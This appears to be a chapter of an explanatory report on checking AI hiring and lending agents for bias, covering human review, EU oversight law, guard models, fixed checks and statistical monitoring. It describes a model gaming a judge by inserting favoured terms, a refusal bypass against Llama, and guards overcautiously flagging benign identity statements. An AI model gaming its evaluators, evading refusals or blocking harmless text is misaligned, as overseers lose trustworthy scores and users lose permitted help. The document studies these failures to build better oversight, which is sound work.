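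A better AI may also make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both used a higher-quality one. If an agent is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer can check many files without finding a mistake and may stop looking.

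### Recruiters on a Danish platform

Kaya and Bogers studied real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. For each vacancy, an AI first recommends 100 candidates. Recruiters can check this list and then search for more, or skip it and only search. The search results hide names, photographs, birth dates and gender.

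The study covered 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. Where a candidate's gender wasn't on record, the researchers inferred it from the first name.

They measured fairness with this ratio:

(women contacted ÷ women with CVs online) / (men contacted ÷ men with CVs online)

They calculated it each month for all vacancies together and averaged the monthly results. For the AI's recommendations, they counted only as many people from the top of each list as the recruiter eventually contacted.

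| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| AI's top recommendations, where recruiters checked the list | 0.710 |
| People contacted from the checked list | 0.791 |
| People contacted through later searches for the same vacancies | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted for those vacancies | 0.854 |
| People contacted where recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |

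For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, their review raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791, which closed more than a quarter of the gap to equality. But the recommendations still had an effect, since the group contacted from the list was less balanced than the group recruiters found by searching on their own.

The ratio doesn't directly measure discrimination, because its denominators include everyone with a CV online, whether or not they could do the job. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have CVs online. Recruiters contact 100 people for electricians' jobs, 80 of them men, and 50 for nursing jobs, 35 of them women. Even if the proportion of women contacted for each occupation matches the proportion of women available in it, recruiters contact 55 women and 95 men in total, a ratio of 0.58.

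The mix of jobs can't explain everything, though. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within 87 job categories, recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians, 0.73 for childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, and 1.39 for executives and board members.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for more diverse lists, perhaps subconsciously. But the search results hid gender, so recruiters would have had to guess it from other details. A simpler possibility is that they judged CVs by somewhat different criteria from the AI's and so didn't repeat all of its mistakes.

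### Did seeing the list make later searches fairer?

The highest ratio, 0.876, came from searches that recruiters made after checking the AI's list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining human and AI recruiting is more than the sum of its parts, and that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches. This is the weakest part of the study, because recruiters chose which vacancies to check the list for, often based on how difficult a vacancy seemed or on its industry.

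The vacancies where recruiters checked the AI's list differed from those where they skipped it, even before any review. The AI's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the checked vacancies and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the skipped ones, a difference of about 0.03. Among the people recruiters contacted, the difference was 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, but that figure covers only the later searches.) Much of the apparent benefit of combining human and AI recruiting may therefore come from which vacancies recruiters checked.

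The later searches may also look fairer because the recruiter has already contacted more of the suitable men. Suppose ten men and ten women suit a vacancy, and the recruiter contacts six of the men and four of the women from the AI's list. Four men and six women remain, so the recruiter will tend to find more women than men in later searches, even if their judgement hasn't changed.

In the same study, less than 3% of the variation in fairness between vacancies came from differences between recruiters, so replacing or retraining a few individuals would probably change little. Fairer lists also didn't get fewer positive replies from candidates, and the correlation was slightly positive, though close to zero.

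### Why the results differ

Reviewers are most likely to copy a recommendation when they have little else to base a decision on. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among equally good candidates under time pressure. The Italian and German professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and other ways, and they had money at stake. The Danish recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could look for better candidates themselves.

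The headline figures also exaggerate the difference between the two experiments. A reviewer in either experiment who ignored the AI would agree with it about half the time, so 90% agreement is a shift of 40 percentage points and 55% is a shift of 5. Even the smaller shift would change 500 of 10,000 paired choices, and it has a consistent direction, unlike ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

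Reviewers also knew different things about the candidates. Participants in the two experiments could see race, or gender and nationality, so their own preferences could affect the outcome. Recruiters using Jobindex's search results had much less opportunity to act on a preference for men or women.

All three studies gave reviewers information that didn't come from the AI they were checking, but in many workplaces that is no longer true. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was already helping to define the job's requirements, write the interview criteria and summarise conversations with candidates. When a recruiter checks a ranking against summaries written by the same agent, the two may agree because they share the same bias. The study can't show how common this is,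 because its sample was small and made up of volunteers, but it describes a weakness that the experiments didn't test.

### How to design a better review

The three studies suggest several ways to improve review, but they tested few of them directly.

| Design choice | Did a study compare it with an alternative? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less biased recommendations | Yes, at random, in both experiments | Choices became more even, except on nationality |
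| An implicit-association test first | Yes, at random | Choices became less stereotypical, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | No | No reviewer had to do this |
| Access to candidates the agent left out | No | All reviewers had it |
| More time | No | Only indirect evidence |
| Authority to overrule the agent | No | All reviewers had it |

The best-supported way to improve reviewers' decisions is therefore to make the agent's recommendations less biased before reviewers see them. This limits how far an employer can substitute review for other constraints, such as redaction.

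Judging a file before seeing the agent's recommendation should help because the reviewer forms an opinion that the agent hasn't influenced. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on an AI's wrong advice about healthy meals when the design made them think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. But reviewers then have to read every file properly, which takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

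An organization can measure how much an agent's recommendations influence reviewers by hiding them for a random sample of cases. Suppose a lender's loan officers approve 20 of 100 applications that the agent refused when they can't see the refusal, but only 5 of 100 similar applications when they can. Seeing the refusal has then prevented 15 approvals. The lender can't tell from these figures which decisions were right, but it knows that the review is much less independent than it looks. Comparing the figures for different groups of applicants would show whether the effect is larger for one of them.

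Reviewers can copy an AI's choices even when they have the résumés of the people it rejected, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did. A reviewer of a real agent may see even less, such as only a shortlist of ten from 500 applicants. The employer could add some randomly chosen rejected applicants to the list without marking them as rejected. In the first worked example, the agent rejected 425 people from group B, 25 of whom would have advanced at group A's rate. A random sample of 40 from the 425 would include two or three of those 25 on average, so the employer would need to repeat the exercise regularly.

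Reviewers need enough time because reading a file takes longer than approving a recommendation. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 tasks (15%), which were then excluded from the results. This suggests that four minutes wasn't always enough for careful reading. Kaya and Bogers think heavier workloads may explain why fairness at Jobindex varied from month to month, but they didn't test this. For the lender, spending ten minutes on each of the 1,320 refusals in group B would take 220 hours a month. Spending one minute on each would take 22 hours, but the officer would have little time to do more than agree.

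Formal authority to overrule the AI isn't enough either, since every reviewer in these studies had it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Italian and German professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends giving people such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. The study didn't test either measure.

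Useful guidance would have reviewers base each override on something specific in the file, such as a qualification the agent missed. If the employer also records each override and its reason, it can check for selective overriding. In the earlier example, the reviewer overturned none of 50 recommendations for group A and 5 of 50 for group B. Chance alone could produce a difference that large, but 0 of 500 compared with 50 of 500 would need an explanation.

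A reviewer who can't see applicants' groups can't easily favour one, but also can't notice when the agent does. The employer can have one person judge files without names and another compare the groups' totals. In the EU, comparing totals by ethnicity used to be legally difficult for employers. A change to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 is now law, and it allows employers that use high-risk AI to process such data to detect and correct bias, under the same strict conditions as providers.

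### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny people loans, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

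- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The article doesn't require a person to review every decision. It requires human confirmation only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data, where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

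These duties don't apply to hiring and credit systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

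Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without meeting these duties.

Making people aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. The Italian and German professionals knew that their AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still changed their choices. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn users in the manual, but the employer decides how long a recruiter has to review each file.

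Under existing data protection law, it matters whether a person was really involved in the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Having an employee sign the refusal doesn't necessarily change that.

The *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out when human involvement in a decision is meaningful. Reviewers must actively check the AI's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need real influence over the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the AI. They must also weigh up the recommendation and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. If their involvement is only a token gesture, the decision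 counts as solely automated, and the legal safeguards for such decisions apply.

This test would catch an officer who approves every refusal in a few seconds, but it measures how people review decisions, not whether they correct bias. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had every résumé and were completely free to choose, yet they still reproduced most of the AI's bias. To find out whether a review corrects bias, an employer has to measure its results, for example by giving reviewers matched applications with biased recommendations and counting how many of the recommendations they overturn.

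## Can another model check the agent for bias?

In the lending example, careful human review of the refusals would take a loan officer 220 hours a month. A second model could process them in minutes and apply the same instructions to every file. Engineers call a model used this way a guard model.

### How a guard model works

A guard model receives the agent's output or proposed action and a written standard, such as "Reject applicants only for reasons listed in the job description". It returns a score or a verdict, and ordinary software acts on the result.

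Suppose the hiring agent rejects an applicant with the comment "At 58, she may struggle with our pace", and the guard flags it. The software can block the rejection, have the agent try again, have a model rewrite the comment, or refer the file to a recruiter.

The policy checks described earlier apply fixed rules. A guard model can also judge wording that nobody anticipated, but its verdict depends on how well it applies the standard.

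### What RAIL Guard achieved

In *RAIL Guard* (2026), Verma, Prasun and Kumar tested a system that scores outputs from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. All three work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the system. They collected 4,276 outputs from four models on health, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. Of these, 426 (10%) scored below 7 overall. They tried to repair those 426 in three ways, with up to three attempts each.

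| Method | Outputs brought up to standard | Usefulness afterwards, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output and retry without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Have the same model revise it using the guard's feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate, safety-tuned model rewrite it using the feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The failing outputs had started with an average usefulness of 4.70, so the most successful method made them 22.3% less useful.

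In this test, an output succeeded if an automatic scorer rated it highly enough. The rewriting model received the scorer's feedback and tried again until the score was high enough, so the 96.9% partly measures how well one model can meet another's scoring criteria. No human experts checked the scores. RAIL Guard's quick and thorough scoring modes correlated at only 0.46, which suggests that a different scorer would have passed different outputs. The usefulness ratings came from GPT-5.2, one of the four models that had written the outputs.

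The results are limited evidence about fairness, because only 3.3% of outputs failed on it and the 96.9% refers to the overall score. Fairness scores rose on average with all three methods, but safety and privacy improved most. An output can also fail on one quality but pass overall, and so never be sent for repair. For example, 93% of outputs failed on transparency, but only 10% failed overall. An employer that used such a system would need a separate minimum score for fairness.

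Rewriting is also risky when the text reports a decision. A model could turn the comment about the 58-year-old into "We are proceeding with candidates whose experience more closely matches the role". The new text might score well for fairness, but the applicant would still lose the interview because of her age, and the evidence would be gone. If a guard flags a biased reason, the employer should keep the original text and have someone reconsider the decision.

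Verma and colleagues also tested the guard on actions. They ran 400 scenarios with each of four models under four arrangements, 6,400 runs in total. Three annotators had agreed on which actions were safe. Without a guard, the agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs. Checking each tool call before it ran lowered this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a blocked call lowered it to 7.1%. The drop from 10.6% to 7.1% is the 33% reduction the researchers report, but the difference between 7.7% and 7.1% could easily be chance. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

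About two thirds of the unsafe actions therefore still happened. The scenarios covered payments, health data, email, files and system administration, where an action such as exposing a password file is dangerous no matter who is involved. But an agent uses the same tool for a biased rejection as for a fair one, so the choice of tool doesn't reveal bias.

### What a guard can detect in one decision

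How much a guard can detect depends on how openly the agent's text expresses the bias.

| What the hiring agent writes | Can a guard detect bias from the text alone? |
|---|---|
| A slur | Usually |
| "At 58, she may struggle with our pace" | Yes, because the text states the prejudice |
| "He would suit a less client-facing role" | Sometimes, if nothing in the file supports it |
| "Solid experience, but limited evidence of leadership" | No, if it is also a plausible reading of the file |

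Tests of commercial moderation services show how much harder indirect prejudice is to catch. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services with more than five million queries in 2024. On a set of mostly explicit online comments, Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful ones and Google's Perspective missed 21%. On a set of implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs, Amazon's service missed 52% and Perspective missed 75%. The two sets also differed in length and origin, as the explicit comments were longer and the implicit ones were partly machine-written.

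A better guard could narrow that difference, but it couldn't solve the problem in the table's last row. Suppose the agent wrote the sentence about limited evidence, but would have written "a natural leader" about the same file under another name. The sentence it wrote is polite, relevant and perhaps defensible. The bias lies in the difference between the two assessments, and the guard has only one. Asking the agent for its reasons may not help either, since the explanations in Karvonen and Marks's experiment did not reveal the bias.

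### Giving the guard a matched pair

Software can easily produce the missing assessment by copying the application, changing the name, and running the agent on both versions before either result takes effect. The guard then receives two assessments of what should be the same candidate.

If the agent invites the candidate in one version and rejects them in the other, an ordinary program can detect the difference. A guard model becomes useful when the decisions match but the wording doesn't, for example when one summary says the candidate "led" a project and the other says they "assisted with" it. The averaging described earlier works only on scores, so the software can't use it to reconcile the two summaries.

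The checking model should examine the agent's wording as well as whether it refuses. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested GPT-4 and a Llama model on prompts that differed only in the identity mentioned, and found differences in tone and hedging that refusal rates did not reveal. The largest differences were small to medium, about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

Some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose the hiring agent processes 10,000 applications, and its decisions on the two versions differ in 800 cases, 300 because of the name and 500 because of random variation. If the software sends all 800 to a recruiter, the recruiter will see all 300 decisions that the name changed, and no one has to work out beforehand which ones they are. A guard that received the rejections one at a time could not find them. To estimate how many differences the name causes, the employer also needs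 to run some applications twice under the same name.

The software should remove the names from both assessments and shuffle the order of the assessments before the guard compares them. Otherwise the guard's own bias could affect which assessment it rates as reasonable. Like averaging, the comparison tests only the feature that the software swaps, so swapping names would not reveal a penalty for mentioning a women's chess club.

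### Biases in the guard itself

A guard model learns what counts as harmful from examples people labelled, and it can learn their biases too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English as they were to label other tweets offensive. Part of the problem came from the labels. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive.

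Safety training can also protect some groups more than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) adapted prompts from an existing dataset into 800 templates that request harmful text, such as a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve education. It inserted each of 41 groups into every template and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (at two safety settings). A consistent model would refuse a request no matter which group it named.

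Responses differed significantly between groups in 15 of the 16 combinations of model setting and characteristic (gender, sexual orientation, religion and nationality). The exception was gender in GPT-4o. On average, the models refused requests about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews most often, and requests about Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists least often.

The protection was also easy to get around. The researchers took harmful text that Llama had written about one group and asked it to adapt the text to a group it had refused to target. This worked in 89.5% of 500 attempts. The refusals therefore depended much more on which group the request named than on what it said about that group. The study tested older models' own refusals, not separate guard models, but a guard with the same pattern might block a demeaning comment about a Mexican applicant and allow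 the same comment about a Canadian.

A guard can also be too sensitive to the mention of a group. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B responded to the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by refusing to provide anything discriminatory. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, two of three small general-purpose models flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

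*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three dedicated guard models flagged sentences from web pages as unsafe.

| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
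| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

These rates are high because the test used only sentences that at least one of four text filters had already flagged. The sentences also weren't matched for content, which may explain some of the differences. For example, a filter for sexual vocabulary had flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of a sample that the guards flagged, but they were judging whether to remove text from training data, and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed.

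Pairs of sentences that differ in only one term give better evidence. Hartmann and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of neutral terms and swapped one for the other in otherwise identical sentences. From this and their other tests, they concluded that the moderation services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Google's moderation service labelled 385 texts as toxic in one set of 400 about Jewish people, although half of the set was harmless.

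A hiring guard with this fault might hold up an applicant because the agent's summary mentions that they volunteer for a gay rights charity or belong to a Black Student Union. An employer can test for this by swapping the group named in a summary and counting how often the guard's decision changes.

Swapping group names won't reveal every bias, though. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models expressed fairly positive views of African Americans when the text named their race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) reports a related problem in reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English, and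 they often gave the African American Language texts lower scores.

Changing the guard's cutoff may not fix its bias. *How AI Fails* (2025), a small test of one older toxicity classifier, reports that the classifier treated one dialect worse than another at any sensitivity setting. The guard's test set therefore needs the same content in several dialects as well as under several names.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

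A guard from another company may miss some of the agent's mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time.

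The researchers also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 jobs, a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had an estimated correlation of 0.65. The estimate was only 0.02 higher for two models from the same company. It rose to about 0.74 if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

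These correlations probably overstate how similar the models' mistakes are. If the human rater scores a résumé two points too high, both models appear to be two points too low, even if they are right. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because the questions have known answers, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The tests still give good reason to doubt that changing the supplier makes a guard independent.

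Shared errors are a particular problem when a guard works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's. Kim and colleagues found that model judges used this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge has made the same mistake. In hiring, if the agent rejects a candidate it has underrated, a guard that underrates the same candidate will confirm the rejection.

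*Monocultural Biases* separates shared judgements of merit from shared bias. After the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the ten models' hiring choices became much more alike, mostly because they agreed more about qualifications, which isn't a fault. But all ten trained models also favoured younger applicants, with callback rates 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points lower for older ones. If an employer used one of these models to check another, both would be biased against older applicants.

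The study also measured the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models chose over a rival less than half the time. That share rose from 5.6% with the raw models to 17.3% with the trained ones. With the trained models, it was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The models were small enough to run on a single processor, and larger ones may behave differently.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses the term "shared blind spot" for cases that several models all get wrong. Checking with a second model adds little protection in these cases. Comparing matched pairs is less exposed to this problem because the evidence comes from the agent's own two results. An ordinary program can detect that one version got an interview and the other didn't, even if every available model would have made the same biased choice.

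### Putting fixed checks above the guard

If a guard can be biased and share the agent's mistakes, its approval shouldn't be final. Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that fixed checks should have more authority than a model judge, so the judge's approval can't override a fixed check's rejection.

The argument comes from a system that improves the instructions of agents that review contracts and code. One model proposes a change to the instructions. Software checks the proposal against fixed rules, such as a limit on the number of edits, and then a judge model reviews it. The system applies the change only if both approve. It then runs the agent on test cases and reverses the change if the agent does worse than before.

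Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of them, but testing then showed that they made the agent worse. In one case the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge had read only the proposed instructions, so it couldn't see how the agent would behave.

Better instructions for a judge didn't help much either. Wahi rewrote the instructions for a separate judge, which scored code quality, over several rounds without improving its agreement with reference scores. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement slightly, from 25 of 54 cases at the start to 28, but 39 of the 54 reference scores had themselves come from a model.

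Repeated attempts also create a risk that scores will rise without any real improvement. In one case, a model edited an agent's explanations to include terms that the judge rated highly. The measured quality of the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding problems. RAIL Guard's rewriting loop could reward the same behaviour, because each attempt gives the rewriting model more information about what the scorer accepts.

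These were contract and code reviews, so they don't show how well the arrangement would control bias. A hiring agent, for example, could be required to name a requirement from the job description that the applicant doesn't meet each time it rejects someone. A program would block the rejection if the requirement isn't in the job description, or if the applicant's form shows that they meet it. The guard would read the remaining rejections and could block more of them, but it couldn't release one that the program had blocked.

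An over-sensitive guard could still do harm by blocking invitations to applicants whose files mention certain groups. The employer can avoid this by letting the guard hold rejections but not invitations. The fixed checks need testing too, because they catch only what somebody wrote them to catch. Wahi's software rejected some changes because its limit was stricter than the one in the instructions of the model that proposed them.

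Some failures have no mechanical remedy. Wahi lists the judge's leniency as only partly addressed, and the failure modes left open include these two:

- **Severity misordering:** the judge treats a trivial fault as more important than a serious one. It failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, because the agent hadn't flagged a stray semicolon.
- **Semantic-equivalence rigidity:** the judge rejects a correct explanation because it doesn't use the expected words.

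A hiring guard with the first fault might flag the word "chairman" in a summary but approve a rejection based on a career break for childcare. A guard with the second fault might reject a sound reason for inviting a candidate if the recruiter's wording differs from the job description's. A fixed rule can require a reason and check it against a list, but it takes judgement to decide whether one reason is more serious than another or means the same thing.

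## How reliable can containment be made?

A program can check that every rejection cites a requirement from the job description, and it will never skip the check. A guard model that judges whether the reason was good will sometimes be wrong. "Reliable" can therefore mean that a constraint's design rules out a failure, that the probability of a failure is known, or only that the constraint did well in tests.

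### Kinds of guarantee

A guarantee by construction always holds because the design leaves no way to break it. Deleting names from a file before the model reads it is one example. Wahi applied the same principle to a system that improves agents' instructions. The models that propose changes have no tools, so they can't look up the answers to the test cases. This protection works "by construction rather than by instruction", so it doesn't depend on the models obeying a rule not to look.

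A probabilistic guarantee allows a stated chance of failure. For example, a lender might be able to show a 95% probability that the gap between two groups is below 5 points. The calculation depends on assumptions, usually that future applicants will resemble the ones in the data.

In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, fixed rules reduced flips by a median of 49%, but this result doesn't guarantee the same reduction with other models or files.

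| Constraint | Kind of claim | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting names before the model reads a file | By construction | A deleted name can't affect the decision | The software misses a name, or other clues reveal the person's group |
| A fixed rule applied to a form | By construction | Identical forms get the same decision | The model fills in the form differently for similar people |
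| A policy check on tool calls | By construction | An action that breaks a rule never runs | The rule is wrong, or a permitted action does the harm |
| A fairness shield with a fixed horizon | By construction | The final gap is within the limit | The group labels are wrong |
| An energy shield | Stated probability | The gap is likely to be within a range after a given number of decisions | The agent's behaviour changes |
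| A guard model or a human reviewer | Observed in tests | Nothing | New cases differ from the test cases |

An average can also hide failures that a guarantee for every case would rule out. Cano and colleagues contrast their shields with earlier methods that are fair only on average over many runs. A method that favoured group A by 20 points in half of all years and group B by 20 points in the other half would have an average gap of zero but be unfair every year.

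The guarantees by construction are the strongest, but each covers a narrow claim. None of them ensures that the right people get interviews.

### A method that can refuse to give an answer

To get a probabilistic guarantee, an employer has to turn a limited amount of test data into a claim about future applicants. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a family of methods for this called Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is zero or less when the behaviour is acceptable, and a tolerable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must satisfy

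Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data and a(D) is the model the algorithm produces from it. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time.

The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one to choose a candidate model that predicts well and seems likely to pass a safety test. It then runs the test on the other part, which it did not use to choose the model, and calculates a plausible upper bound on g. If that bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

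An employer could test a complete hiring agent in the same way, with all its constraints in place. Suppose group B's selection rate must be no more than 10 points below group A's, with 95% confidence. On the held-back applications, the agent selects 20% of group A and 16% of group B. The observed gap is 4 points, but the true gap could be larger. With n applications from each group, the upper bound is approximately

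0.04 + 1.645 × √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84)/n]

The agent passes with 400 applications from each group, where the bound is 8.5 points, but fails with 200, where the bound is 10.3 points. The agent may well be acceptable, but with only 200 applications per group, the employer doesn't have enough evidence to justify using it.

The formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is nearly but not exactly true for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on an approximation like this. Hoeffding's inequality, a stricter formula, avoids this assumption but requires more data. The agent in the example would pass with about 220 applications from each group under the approximation and about 830 under Hoeffding's inequality.

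The researchers tested their Seldonian method on data from 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. The project's website at UMass compares this task to filtering job applicants' résumés. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

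In another test, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade point average would be above 3.0, with five definitions of fairness applied one at a time. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, and they did so without losing much accuracy. Two existing methods for training fair models each violated at least one definition.

The guarantee fails if the applicants change, for instance because the employer starts advertising in another country. It also fails if the employer keeps revising the agent until a version passes. If ten unacceptable versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the employer would have to limit each version's chance of passing to 0.5%. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent harmful behaviour that the user never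 thought of.

The version for sequences of decisions adopts a new policy only if, with high probability, the chosen measure of harm won't rise above its level under the existing policy. An employer could use this rule when a supplier releases a new model, and keep the old one until evidence shows that the new one is no more biased.

### How many decisions it takes to notice a leak

A constraint that passed its tests can stop working later, and the employer has to notice. Suppose an agent has started to select 20% of group A and 16% of group B, which is exactly the four-fifths threshold. The number of decisions needed from each group to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

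n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For rates of 20% and 16%, the employer would need about 1,450 decisions from each group. With 500 from each, the chance of detecting the difference is 38%. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 20% from 18% would take about 6,000 decisions from each group.

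If one group is small, the employer has to wait for enough of its members to apply.

| Group B's share of applicants | Decisions needed from group B | Total applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,450 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 780 | 15,700 |
| 2.5% | 760 | 30,600 |

The last row could describe women from an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of applicants. An employer with 10,000 applicants a year would need three years of data to detect a four-fifths disparity against them, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

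Testing with matched applications takes far fewer cases. Suppose changing the name alters 8% of decisions, 6% in favour of the name from group A and 2% in favour of the name from group B. About 390 pairs are enough to detect this 4-point effect, and the employer can create them before the agent handles any real applicants. But the employer still needs the totals to find disparities caused by proxies or by the rules themselves.

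### Continuous monitoring

An employer may catch a problem earlier by repeating the statistical test as each week's data arrives, but every repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Even if the agent treats both groups equally, the probability of at least one false alarm within a year is about a third when the test is run weekly at the 5% significance level.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this. In a simple version, the software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B. Before each pair of decisions, it bets a fraction λ of its stake that the applicant from group A will do better. The stake is multiplied by 1 + λ if the agent selects only the applicant from group A, and by 1 − λ if it selects only the applicant from group B. Otherwise the stake stays the same.

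If both groups have the same selection rate, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An employer that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, no matter how often it checks the data or how long it keeps monitoring.

If the rates are 20% and 16%, the best fraction to bet is about 0.135, and the stake typically reaches 20 after about 1,100 pairs. If the rates are 20% and 10%, betting the best fraction for those rates takes only about 150 pairs. The employer doesn't know the best fraction beforehand, so the software has to learn it, which takes longer. Monitoring limits how long a leak lasts, but it can't prevent the first losses. With rates of 20% and 16%, about 44 people in group B will have missed an interview by the time the alarm sounds, even if the software bets the best fraction from the start.

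### New York's mandatory audits

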